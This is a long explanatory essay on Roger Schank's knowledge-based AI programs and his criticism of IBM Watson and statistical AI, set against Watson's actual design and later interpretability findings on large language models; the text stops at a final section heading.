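# Roger Schank's criticism of deep learning and statistical AI

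## What Schank meant by understanding, and the programs he built to show it

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science who spent much of his career trying to get computers to understand ordinary stories. He earned his doctorate in linguistics at the University of Texas (University of Pittsburgh, *Roger C. Schank*) and taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973, at Yale from 1974 to 1989, and then at Northwestern (Northwestern Engineering, *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, 2023). Late in life he turned against what companies and newspapers had begun to call AI. In *Stop the AI BS already* (2017), he described it as "all about counting words and finding superficial patterns among them." He died two months after ChatGPT appeared and is not known to have commented on it or similar programs.

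There are two broad ways to get a machine to handle language. The first is for people to write down what the machine needs to know, such as what a restaurant is, who works there and why customers pay. This is knowledge representation, the writing of facts, events and goals in a form that a program can reason with. Schank (2016), in *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research by misusing the word "cognitive?"*, called it the cornerstone of AI. The second is to have a program extract regularities from a large amount of text or other data. In this report, "statistical AI" means any system built this second way. Deep learning is the branch of statistical AI that trains neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units, by adjusting the numerical weights on their connections to reduce error. A large language model is a deep-learning system that engineers train first to predict the next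 piece of text, and then usually to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Schank belonged wholly to the first camp. His *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975) defines understanding as fitting new information into an already organized view of the world. By that definition, a program shows its understanding by what it can add to a text.

### Meaning without words

Schank first had to decide how a machine should store meaning. He wanted one form for each meaning, whatever words or language expressed it. In *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency* (1975), he argued that words could not be that form. People can say the same thing in many ways, so a memory full of sentences would need constant checking to see whether two of them stated the same fact. Words are also ambiguous, and people in memory experiments tend to remember the gist of a sentence but forget its wording. In his scheme, called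 conceptual dependency, every event has an actor, an action drawn from a list of twelve primitive acts, and whatever that action requires, such as an object or a recipient.

Take the sentence "John bought a book from Mary." There is no act of buying on the list. There is ATRANS, the transfer of an abstract relationship such as possession, and the sentence breaks into two of them, each causing the other:

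- ATRANS of money by John, from John to Mary
- ATRANS of the book by Mary, from Mary to John

Schank represented "John bought a book from Mary" and "Mary sold John a book" as the same pair of ATRANS acts, or transfers of possession, one for the book and one for the money. A program that has read one sentence can therefore answer a question phrased like the other. Other acts cover physical movement (PTRANS), taking something into the body (INGEST), passing on information (MTRANS) and forming a new thought (MBUILD). The verb "take" usually means an ATRANS, but "take an aspirin" is an INGEST. Schank's student Christopher Riesbeck wrote a program that told the two apart by checking, among other things, whether the object was a medicine.

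Schank's short list of acts reduced the number of inference rules a programmer had to write. For example, someone who sees, hears or reads something probably knows it afterward. A programmer would have to write that rule separately for each English verb, but only once for MTRANS, which covers all three. Schank added an act to the list only if it brought inferences that no existing act covered. He never treated the list as final, and in *Language and Memory* (1980) he admitted that his group had cared more about whether the system was usable than whether it was ultimately correct.

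### The restaurant story

Primitive acts can represent the meaning of a single sentence, but rules about transfer and movement do not fill the gaps between sentences. "John went into a restaurant" does not imply that John ordered or paid, yet readers expect both. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson filled these gaps with the script, a stored sequence of the usual events in a familiar situation. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) presented scripts along with a program that used them, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism).

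The classic example, which Schank retold in another blog post of 2017, is very dull. John goes into a restaurant, orders lobster, pays the check and leaves. Here it is beside the restaurant script that Schank had sketched in 1975 from the customer's point of view:

| Scene | Events in the script | Events in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | go in (PTRANS), look for a table (MBUILD), go to it (PTRANS), sit down (MOVE) | John goes in |
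| Ordering | get the menu (ATRANS), look at it (ATTEND), decide (MBUILD), tell the waitress (MTRANS) | He orders lobster |
| Eating | receive the food (ATRANS), eat it (INGEST) | none |
| Exiting | ask for the check (MTRANS), tip the waitress (ATRANS), go to the cashier (PTRANS), pay (ATRANS), go out (PTRANS) | He pays and leaves |

SAM first turned each sentence into conceptual dependency. A mention of a restaurant, in the right context, called up the restaurant script, and the program then matched each later sentence to an event in it. The script used the same slot for the food ordered and the food eaten, so once "lobster" filled it, the program could answer "What did John eat?" even if the text never mentioned eating. It could also identify whom he paid, because the script included a cashier.

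SAM could answer harder questions because it tracked the causal links between events. In one story, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh teaching slides *Understanding Connected Text*, a restaurant is out of hot dogs, John asks for a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he leaves. SAM answered "Probably" when asked whether John sat down. When asked whether he paid, it answered that he had not, because he was angry about the hamburger and left. An early version of SAM took about eight minutes of computer time to expand a nine-sentence story, about a bus trip, a picked pocket and a restaurant bill the customer couldn't pay, into a chain of 56 main events.

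Choosing the right script was a weak point in Schank's approach. He relied partly on key words, with restrictions so that a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant would not trigger the script for eating there. The restrictions did not always work. Given the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere", FRUMP, a faster successor to SAM, reported an earthquake, according to the University of Pittsburgh slides. Schank later used "key word analysis" as a term of abuse for programs that answer by matching words in a question to words in stored text. His own programs also matched key words, but they had knowledge about what usually happens next and why, though FRUMP applied the wrong knowledge to the headline about the Pope.

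Scripts also do not cover every situation. Schank offered a two-sentence story in which John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes to get some arsenic. Readers have no stored routine for this, but they understand it because they know that people want power and know some of the ways they go about getting it. Schank and his students therefore began writing down goals and plans too.

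### From scripts to remembered cases

In 1979, the psychologists Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found that people confuse stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor. This led Schank to study memory, because people should not confuse the two if the mind keeps the dentist script and the doctor script as separate units. He considered a broader script for visits to any health professional, but people might also confuse the dentist with the accountant, and a script broad enough for both would be far from the concrete experience that scripts were supposed to come from. He concluded that people must store an event in the same structures they use to process it. He conceded that the problem had not come up before because AI programs did not usually remember much. SAM, for example, could read a restaurant story but was not changed by it.

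In his book *Dynamic Memory* (1982), Schank argued that people learn when their expectations fail. The failure reminds them of an earlier case, and they revise what they expect. This idea led to case-based reasoning, in which one solves a new problem by recalling a similar old one, adapting its solution and storing the result. In *Case-based Planning* (1986), a Yale dissertation that Schank supervised, Hammond compares this to the way a surgeon works. The surgeon recalls earlier operations and changes what needs changing, rather than assembling an operation from primitive steps.

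Kristian Hammond's program, CHEF, invented Szechwan recipes. Given a request for certain dishes or ingredients, it first checked its memory of past failures for warnings. It then recalled a recipe that met as many of the goals as possible and altered it to meet the rest. A simulator predicted the result. If the dish turned out badly, as when the broccoli in a beef and broccoli dish came out soggy, CHEF traced the causes and used them to choose a repair. It stored the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problems it avoided, and stored the failure under the features that would predict it. After trouble with a strawberry soufflé, for instance, it marked fruit and liquid as warning signs for later soufflés.

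CHEF changed with experience and could learn from a single failure, whereas statistical methods usually need many examples. But Hammond had to supply the first recipes, the rules for modifying them and the simulator's knowledge of cooking.

### "Where's the AI?"

By 1991 Schank was running an institute at Northwestern that built educational software, and visitors kept asking where the AI in it was. Schank (1991) answered in *Where's the AI?* by distinguishing what they might mean by AI. Some people meant whatever made them say "gee whiz". By that definition, a machine stops counting as AI once it works reliably, as had already happened with chess programs. Others were used to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules drawn from human specialists, and looked for an "inference engine". Schank thought this label had been invented for investors. The engine was simple software for testing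 rules, and the hard part had been finding out what the experts knew. In 1982 he had run a panel on the "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding that he expected such overselling to cause.

The view Schank called the magic bullet now looks the most interesting. It starts from a premise he shared, that intelligence depends on knowledge and that getting knowledge into a machine is very hard. Believers in the magic bullet try to get around this difficulty by making the machine efficient enough to connect things to each other without explicitly representing anything. They expect that intelligence "will come for free as a byproduct of unanticipated connections." In another version, somebody discovers the trick in a garage.

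Schank attributed this view to people who wrote him letters and to venture capitalists, adding in a parenthesis "and possibly some connectionists", the researchers who then worked on neural networks. He did not name neural networks themselves, so the passage is weak evidence that he was attacking deep learning 20 years early. A large language model partly fits his description, since nobody writes in the connections it relies on, but "for free" fits badly because training takes so much text and computing.

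Schank thought intelligence requires learning. He argued that a dog that keeps making the same mistake is a dumb dog, and that no system looks very smart if its experiences don't change it. He accepted that, by this standard, nobody, including himself, had yet done any AI.

Schank also judged an idea by whether it would scale up and keep working far beyond the examples in the demonstration. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a junior colleague had a program that recognized the spoken numbers from one to ten. Schank supposed that it compared each sound with ten stored prototypes, and decided that this was not AI because no one could do the same for every word in the language. He noted that Terry Winograd's famous program SHRDLU worked on 31 examples, and that a programmer could match 31 strings to 31 behaviors in a day.

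Schank later partly retracted this. By 1991 he could imagine a computer that stored every English word and compared each sound with them, and he declined to say whether that would be AI. He allowed that a program might qualify as AI if it had either a theory or an algorithm that was likely to scale up. When the size gets big enough, he wrote, "this all ceases to matter." Schank's own test is therefore very favorable to statistical AI.

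### Objections to his programs

Schank's own programs scaled poorly, and most of what is known about this comes from him. SAM managed a few stories in a few domains. FRUMP covered roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. Its Defense Department sponsor wanted to put it to use, so the laboratory hired people to write more knowledge into it, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust. Schank then founded a company whose main product, named ATRANS after the primitive act, read messages about international money transfers between banks. It worked, and banks used it, but it covered one very narrow subject and took something like thirty man-years to build, on top of all the earlier research.

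Schank replied that AI simply takes this much work. Adapting Edison, he described it as one percent inspiration and ninety-nine percent perspiration. He hoped that tools with expert knowledge already built in would make each new system easier to build than the last. He was also willing to settle for less ambitious systems that, he said, "do not know what they know." These were libraries of video stories told by experts, indexed so that the right story came up at the right time, but with no full representation of what the expert was talking about.

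Schank's approach still required people to write out large amounts of knowledge by hand in 2017. He recalled that for a program to read news stories about diplomatic visits, his group had to spell out what happens on such a visit, why it takes place and what each side hopes to get. He then tried to explain the single word "faith" and found he needed the rules of marriage, the duties of employees and the doctrines of religions. He meant this to show how far the AI of the day was from understanding anything, but it is at least as good an argument for finding a way to acquire knowledge without typing it in. Lohr (2023), in the New York Times obituary *In memoriam*, wrote that programming computers to carry out Schank's ideas proved impractical and that progress came from statistical pattern-matching.

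Joseph Weizenbaum objected on different grounds. He had written ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words back into questions, and had been dismayed to see people confide in it. In his 1976 attack on AI, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he singled out Schank as brilliant but doubted his approach. He allowed that Schank's method might build a structure for the meaning of "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?", but found it hard to see how it could ever interpret the sentence as expressing a shy young man's desperate longing for love. He granted that this didn't prove it was impossible.

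Schank quoted the passage 40 years later, in a blog post of May 15, 2016, and did not dispute it. He called the dinner question "very right-headed" and the least one could ask of an artificial teacher, which should understand what a student feels and needs. He treated the objection as a requirement that a program could meet in principle, and he blamed the lack of progress on the loss of funding in the mid-1980s. He did not say how a structure of primitive acts would represent the longing.

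*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) made the most famous objection, using Schank's story programs as its example. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to other shapes. He becomes so good at this that people outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. He is doing what Schank's computer does, and he understands nothing. Some replied that the whole system understands, meaning the man together with his rule book and papers. Searle answered that the man could memorize all of it and still not know a word of Chinese.

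John Searle attacked the claims that a suitably programmed computer literally understands a story and that its program explains how people understand one. He said his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply equally to ELIZA or any other program that simulates thought. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either scripts or statistics over the other.

In his post of May 31, 2016, Schank said he had never held the first claim. He recalled that Searle had visited his laboratory for a week and talked more to the students than to him. Schank wanted programs that worked the way people do, but did not believe the machines would know what they were doing. He used to tell his classes that he was a "fleshist", meaning that if a person said something he would assume the person was thinking, but if a machine said the same thing he would not.

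This answers only half of Searle's attack. Someone who builds programs to operate as the mind does is still committed to something like the second claim, that the program helps explain human understanding, and being a fleshist doesn't defend that claim. It also makes it awkward for Schank to complain, as he did in the same post, that IBM's question-answering system Watson does no thinking, since by his own rule SAM did none either. His criticism of statistical AI can have force only if it rests on what such programs can and cannot do with what they read.

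## The charge that machine learning only counts words

Schank made his case against statistical AI mainly between 2014 and 2017, in interviews, in essays for the website Edge, and in short, angry posts on his blog, *Education Outrage*. He never laid it out as a formal argument, but the pieces fit together into one:

1. Search engines, chatbots and IBM's Watson work by finding which words occur together. Schank wrote this of Watson in October 2015, in *Bob Dylan, IBM, Watson and the lies surrounding massive text processing* (2015).
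2. Words are not ideas. People use words only to get to the ideas underneath, he argued a month later in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), and a text can be about something it never names.
3. Getting from words to ideas takes background knowledge. Reasoning also takes goals, plans for reaching them, some grasp of what other people believe, and past experience to reason from.
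4. Experience has to change what is in memory. "Intelligence is about getting smarter with every interaction," he said in an interview with Faggella (2015), *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, and computers don't do that.
5. Watson and programs like it therefore do not understand what they process, however useful they are.

Schank readily granted that statistical systems were useful. He wrote that Google worked well enough, partly because people had learned what to type into it. In FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, he agreed that machine learning works and can do statistics that no person could. He also thought real AI was possible in principle. He objected to the name "AI", the claims that companies made under it, and the loss of money for his own kind of research. He told Faggella that in the 1980s he would have predicted a truly intelligent machine within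 his lifetime, but that he no longer could because the funding had been missing for 30 years.

Schank wanted to replace word search with something closer to human memory. *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud* (2016) describes a game show on which contestants had to name something a person might hide in a freezer. One said a dead body. Schank supposed that people reach such an answer by picturing a freezer and connecting the picture to something they have seen, in his own case in a movie. Others turn the question into a personal one, such as "What do I have that I often hide?" He was sure that neither text search nor statistics would produce the dead body. His account of how people remember things is plausible, but the dead body is an odd example of what text lacks, since many crime reports and film summaries mention bodies in freezers.

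### "Love fades"

In October 2015 IBM began running a commercial in which Bob Dylan talks with Watson. The computer tells him that it can read 800 million pages per second and that key themes of his work include "time passes" and "love fades". IBM vice president Ann Rubin told the trade magazine Adweek that a customer could "outthink cancer" with such systems. IBM also described Watson as able to understand, reason and learn.

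Schank called IBM's Watson a fraud. One of his examples was Bob Dylan, whom he knew as a protest singer from his own youth in the 1960s. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" belongs to the civil rights movement, but its lyrics mention neither civil rights nor Vietnam, so a program that counted their words would miss what the song was about. Similarly, he wrote, a friend who hears that someone is buying a lot of sleeping pills thinks of suicide even though nobody has used the word.

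Schank was guessing at how IBM had arrived at "love fades", and nobody can check his guess from the commercial. The phrase is also not a ridiculous summary of Dylan's lyrics as a whole. According to the same fan page that Schank quoted against IBM, Dylan moved on from protest to country and pop.

That fan page also weakens Schank's argument. He offered it as an example of human understanding, but it states that Dylan was among the most prominent writers of anti-war and protest songs. A program that had read the page along with the lyrics would have had the missing fact. So the example counts much less against a program that reads what people have written about the lyrics than against one that looks only at the lyrics.

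In *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (2016), Schank went through another commercial line by line. Watson offers a teacher the accumulated knowledge of other educators and a curriculum for each student. She asks how to keep the children quiet, and Watson replies that there is no known solution. Schank pointed out that a good teacher would have started by asking what her problem was. He also asked how Watson had picked "the hardest job in the world" from everything it had read about teaching, and whether it knew the remark might sound condescending. These are fair questions for IBM, but an advertising team wrote the exchange as a joke, so it is not evidence of what the software did.

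### The gymnast's leg

Watson's appearance on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 gave Schank a real performance to criticize. Watson played against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Jennings answered first, incorrectly. Watson then answered "What is a leg?", which was also wrong, because the oddity was Eyser's missing leg.

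In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) argued that Watson could translate "anatomical" into "body part" and knew the names of the parts, but did not know what an oddity is, what gymnasts do, or why anyone would care that one of them lacked a leg.

Schank got some of the facts wrong. He remembered the human answer as "missing an arm", but *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (Lieberman, 2011), published the day after the broadcast, gives it as "missing a hand". He also wrote that Watson "depends on Google" and that a contestant allowed to use Google would do better. But the rules kept Watson off the web during the game, and it searched text that IBM had stored in advance, some of it from web pages.

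These mistakes hardly affect Schank's diagnosis, because David Ferrucci, the head of the Watson project, agreed with it. According to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011), he explained that the computer would not know that a missing leg is odder than anything else. Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at MIT, added that when Watson found a sentence in its store, it could not tell whether somebody had written it because it was true or because it was unusual enough to mention. Lieberman's argument is better than Schank's because it explains why a large amount of text might mislead a machine about ordinary life.

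Still, the clue shows only how Watson failed. Watson won the match, and anyone who calls it a word counter also has to explain the clues it got right.

### How Watson chose an answer

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, described the software, which they called DeepQA. It went through roughly these steps for each clue:

1. **Analysis.** The program parsed the grammar of the clue and looked for the type of answer wanted. In a clue about a chess "maneuver" that involves two pieces of the same color, that word is the type, and the answer is castling. It also looked for relations, such as one place bordering another, and split some clues into parts.
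2. **Candidates.** It searched encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other sources, and drew several hundred possible answers from the results. For about 85% of clues the right answer was somewhere in the top 250.
3. **Filtering.** Quick tests cut the list to about a hundred.
4. **Evidence.** The program searched again with each candidate added to the clue, and more than 50 separate scorers rated what came back.
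5. **Ranking.** A model trained on old questions with known answers combined the scores into a single confidence for each candidate. Watson used that confidence to decide whether to press the buzzer.

Some of the scorers did count words. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the stored sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974," one scorer counted the terms they shared, and another measured the longest similar stretch of text. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third scorer compared the logical structure of the clue and the sentence, and gave Nixon a higher score because he was the one pardoned.

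Schank's conceptual dependency was supposed to record who did what to whom. Watson's version was shallower, because the nodes in its structure were words from the text and it did not break an event such as a pardon down into anything more basic. But the structure still represented the event, and Watson needed it to get the right answer.

Other scorers used stored facts about geography and dates. For a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border, a simple search favored Bolivia because the news had often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Watson chose Argentina, partly on geographical evidence. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817, which left Cervantes.

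Schank's claim in his post of May 31, 2016 that knowledge representation "does not exist at all in Watson" is therefore wrong, at least for the machine that played *Jeopardy!*. But that machine had little of it. Ferrucci and colleagues reported that Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

Watson's developers also reported how well simpler methods performed. An earlier IBM question-answering system, after four weeks of adaptation to Jeopardy!, answered 13% of a sample of clues correctly. By the time of the paper, Watson attempted about 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right. A system that relied on text search alone found a fair number of answers but was poor at estimating which were right.

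Schank also misjudged what Watson learned. Its training taught it how much weight to give different kinds of evidence for different kinds of question, which is much more than learning which words appear together. The first step of his argument is therefore too crude to describe Watson.

The third and fourth steps hold up better. Watson's design gave it no goal of its own outside the game and no idea why a one-legged gymnast is remarkable. It also could not hear the other players. eWeek reported that when Jennings wrongly answered "20s" to a question about when Oreo cookies first appeared, Watson buzzed in with "1920s".

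The paper also leaves open how the software in the later commercials worked. By then IBM was selling several products under the Watson name, including a data-analysis tool called Watson Analytics.

### "Cognitive" computing and a teaching assistant called Jill Watson

IBM liked to call all this "cognitive", and Schank took it personally. He had helped to found the field of cognitive science in 1977, started a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published a book called *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. To him the word meant human thinking. In May 2016 he found "Cognitive Health" and "Cognitive Cooking" on IBM's website. He wrote that people can't match key words in millions of pages, so doing that could hardly be what lets them think.

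He worried that researchers with new ideas about representing medical knowledge would assume that IBM owned the subject and give up. He had a question about a new drug he was taking and could find no text that answered it. He also said he was sure that CHEF, his student's recipe program from the 1980s, was better than IBM's because it reasoned from earlier cases, but he did not compare their recipes.

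The same month, newspapers reported that Ashok Goel, a professor at Georgia Tech, had used a program called Jill Watson as one of the teaching assistants in his AI course. In a post on May 15, 2016, Schank was gentle with Goel, who he assumed was just playing around, but hard on the press. He wrote that the program did no more than ELIZA had done in the 1960s, and possibly less. It found responses that people had written earlier and printed them out.

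Schank contrasted ELIZA with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was building PARRY when he hired Schank in 1968. PARRY was meant to fool therapists, but Colby was also using it to test his theory of paranoia. Schank assumed that Goel's program was not an attempt to understand teaching assistants.

Schank thought a real artificial mentor would have to work out what a student didn't understand, track whether its help was working, and decide when to explain and when to ask questions. The program Jill Watson apparently answered questions about due dates and assignments. Schank admitted that human assistants spend much of their time on such questions, and concluded that a program can replace them where the job is already robotic.

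Schank did not describe how Jill Watson selected its answers, so the comparison with ELIZA is only an assertion. He raised the obvious objection himself, that a program might be useful in very large online courses even if it did none of what he asked of a mentor. He thought Goel's might be, but wrote that he was "not fundamentally interested in that question". His main disagreement with the people building such systems was about goals, since he wanted to understand how people do the job and they wanted programs that did it.

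In his essay for Edge, Schank told the history of AI as a split between those who copy humans and those who try to "out compute" them. He claimed that chess programmers turned to imitating experts when calculation did not work. But calculation did work for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

### What he had to say about deep learning

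Schank's main targets were search engines, Watson and chatbots with prepared answers. He mentioned deep learning only in passing and did not discuss how neural networks learn. In a post of May 3, 2016, he wrote, "These days, unfortunately, AI seems to mean 'deep learning' whatever that is." Six days later he remarked that deep-learning computers never get bored, because boredom requires having a goal and being kept from it.

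He came closest in that May 3 post, which discussed face and speech recognition, two areas that deep learning had transformed in the previous few years. He agreed that face recognition was pretty good, but called it counting pixels and matching patterns. He said that people also see at once that a stranger looks frightening or untrustworthy, and that Facebook was not working on that. This is a different task from recognizing a face, and he gave no reason why a network trained on people's reactions to faces couldn't learn it.

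Schank told a friend something in Hungarian, and the friend could not repeat a word of it or even say where one word ended and the next began. Schank argued that people can hear speech only because they have heard the words before and expect certain things in the context. "Understanding involves guessing about what someone is likely to say," he wrote.

This is a good observation, but it does not separate people from statistical systems. Speech recognizers had for decades estimated which word was likely to come next, and engineers train large language models to make the same kind of guess. Schank meant guesses based on a speaker's intentions and interests, and he might well have denied that predicting words is the same thing. He never addressed whether a system can learn about intentions by predicting words.

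He could hardly have done so in 2016, because Google researchers did not publish the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, until June 2017, three months after he complained about programs that count words and find superficial patterns. His known later comments repeat the old charge. An obituary post, *Farewell Roger Schank* (2023), quotes him from about 2019 objecting to articles about AI that really meant "number crunching and pattern matching, not wondering and trying to find out." He wrote that people ask for an explanation when they are confused, and that he wanted to hear about it when an AI did the same.

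### Two predictions

Schank was right that IBM had oversold Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project for cancer care and then shelved it. In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran an article on IBM's retreat from Watson in health care. Schank reissued his 2015 attack with a comment on the article in the blog post *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

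Watson's failure in medicine supports Schank's complaint about its advertising more than his theory of understanding. A medical product can fail because of poor data, awkward software or a bad fit with how doctors work, and a company can exaggerate what any kind of technology will achieve.

His other forecast was wrong. He ended the post of November 19, 2015 with "AI winter is coming soon." A few years later, researchers again talked of a slowdown. Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* quotes a January 2020 BBC report in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities during the 2010s. The same report called that decade arguably the hottest AI summer on record. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a much larger boom, and by late 2026 no winter had come.

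Schank was reasoning from the AI winter of the 1980s. The promises were too large this time as well, and one famous product disappointed. But other statistical systems kept improving, which is probably why investors did not leave.

### The tool he proposed instead

On March 7, 2017, Schank announced that he would fight back with a program of his own, the SPGU Tool, named after *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, his 1977 book with Robert Abelson. The tool was meant to help people in a particular line of work carry out plans, such as a military air campaign, a clinical trial or a consulting project.

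The tool's designers would first write the script for the work, including the goal of each step and the usual obstacles. They would then attach experts' recorded stories, as in Schank's earlier video libraries, to the steps where they might help. Because the user would do all the planning inside the tool, it would always have a record of the current step and its purpose. It could use that record to interpret a typed question, or to offer a story before the user noticed a problem.

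One story came from a pharmaceutical company. It had found a drug that made dogs very happy and quickly moved on to human trials. Some months later the dogs had all killed each other, and the people running the trials did not know. The tool was supposed to bring up this story when someone planning a trial relied on data that needed continued tracking.

Under Schank's plan, if the tool could not determine which advice applied, it would offer a few choices or ask the user a question. If that failed, it would pass the problem to a human expert and add the exchange to its stock of cases. It would therefore have had at least a simple version of the memory he found missing in Watson.

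Like Goel's program Jill Watson, the SPGU Tool would have answered questions by finding a response that a person had prepared earlier. It would have used the user's goals and place in a plan to find that response. This is a real difference, but it concerns how well a program retrieves, and Schank had dismissed Goel's program for retrieving at all. In the 2015 Edge essay he had even called one of his own story libraries AI, because it copied the way people index their memories.

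The announcement ended, "We are building SPGU-T now. Watch this space." Schank's posts in April and May advertised new online courses and, in *Who are these hackers and how did they learn to be hackers?* (2017), reported interviews with hackers. The posts did not mention SPGU-T, and it is unclear whether he ever finished it.

Its narrow scope was deliberate. Schank wrote in the announcement that answering arbitrary questions was well beyond the state of the art, "both now and in the foreseeable future". Less than six years later, ChatGPT was responding to questions on almost any subject without a script for any of them.

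## Whether knowledge of the world can be learned from text

Schank's opponents thought it was a mistake to write knowledge out by hand at all. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira told people working on language to stop looking for elegant theories and gather data instead.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" draws its best evidence from speech recognition and machine translation. People routinely transcribe and translate for their own purposes, so both fields had huge numbers of examples to learn from. The programs relied on counts of short word sequences, and in 2006 Google had released such counts for a trillion words of text. Early translation programs used elaborate rules about grammar and meaning, but by 2009 they consisted mostly of memorized phrases, and engineers added a general rule only where it worked better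 than memorizing, for instance with dates. More data could also make a poor method work. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands of photos and well with millions.

"Counting words" was therefore a fair description of much statistical AI in 2009, and Halevy and colleagues were happy with it. Two of their arguments apply directly to Schank, although they did not name him. They thought language too varied to reduce to "the free combination of a few abstract primitives", which is close to what Schank had attempted with conceptual dependency. They also pointed to the cost of writing knowledge down, since one project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook and the web had a trillion pages.

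Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, turned this into a general rule about AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. This helps at first, and they enjoy it, but progress levels off. Then a method that uses more computation, through search or learning, overtakes them. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In the 1970s DARPA, the defense research agency that also sponsored Schank's laboratory, ran a speech recognition competition. Statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

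Sutton's history is hard to dispute, but his examples are tasks where everyone can agree which program won. Schank could accept that history and still say, as he did of chess computers, that the winning program was not thinking. Neither Sutton's essay nor the one by Halevy and colleagues shows that a program can learn what a text is about by processing a lot of text. Halevy and colleagues called interpreting web pages an unsolved scientific problem.

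### From counting words to predicting them

Suppose a program uses counts of five-word sequences to estimate how likely "lobster" is after "the waiter brought him". It divides the number of times the full sequence appears in its text by the number of times the first four words appear in that order. This works badly for sequences that aren't in the text, which is nearly all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most a trillion of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but many are good English. The program also can't use anything that came before those four words, such as a statement two sentences earlier that John ordered the lobster.

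A large language model has the same task but no table of counts. Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021), in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, describe OpenAI's GPT-3, which chooses each time among 50,000 words and pieces of words. In outline, such a model learns like this:

1. The network turns each piece of the text into a list of numbers.
2. Its layers combine these lists, so that the numbers for "him" can pick up information from "John" and "lobster" further back.
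3. The last layer gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
4. The training program looks at the piece that actually came next and computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave it. If *p* was 1/2 the penalty is 1, and if *p* was 1/1,024 it is 10.
5. The training program changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on to more text.

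GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, far too few to store an answer for every possible context, so training favors whatever helps in many contexts at once. The fact that customers usually eat what they order helps to predict stories about lobster, hamburgers and pizza, however the writer phrases them. A model that keeps track of who ordered what will predict better than one that doesn't. Nobody gives the model a restaurant script, but something like one would be a way to predict many restaurant stories with few weights.

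This is a reason to expect such a model to have knowledge, but it does not guarantee it. Training rewards anything that lowers the penalty, including superficial tricks that work often enough. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it has learned knowledge or such tricks.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence or worked out that the state was Texas.

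Single units in a network tend to be involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They then traced which features had influenced which. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. The model also used a shortcut that skipped this reasoning.

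The substitute only approximates the original model, so the researchers checked the result on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

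Schank had complained that a text can be about something it does not name, and that a program that counts words will miss it. The sentence never mentions Texas, but the model represented Texas and used it to reach the answer. Schank had also wanted conceptual dependency to give each meaning one form, whatever the language. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights Anthropic's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The network had learned to do part of what conceptual dependency was meant to do, though nobody had designed it to.

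This also counts against the Google essay, in which Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to stick to words because abstract representations with no words attached were hard to learn and tended to lose information. They were right about the importance of data, but Schank's view that one has to get from words to ideas has held up better than theirs.

The evidence is still limited. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones. State capitals are also an easy case, and the trace does not show that the model has anything similar for explaining why a customer who is served a burnt hamburger walks out.

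### The questions Schank set

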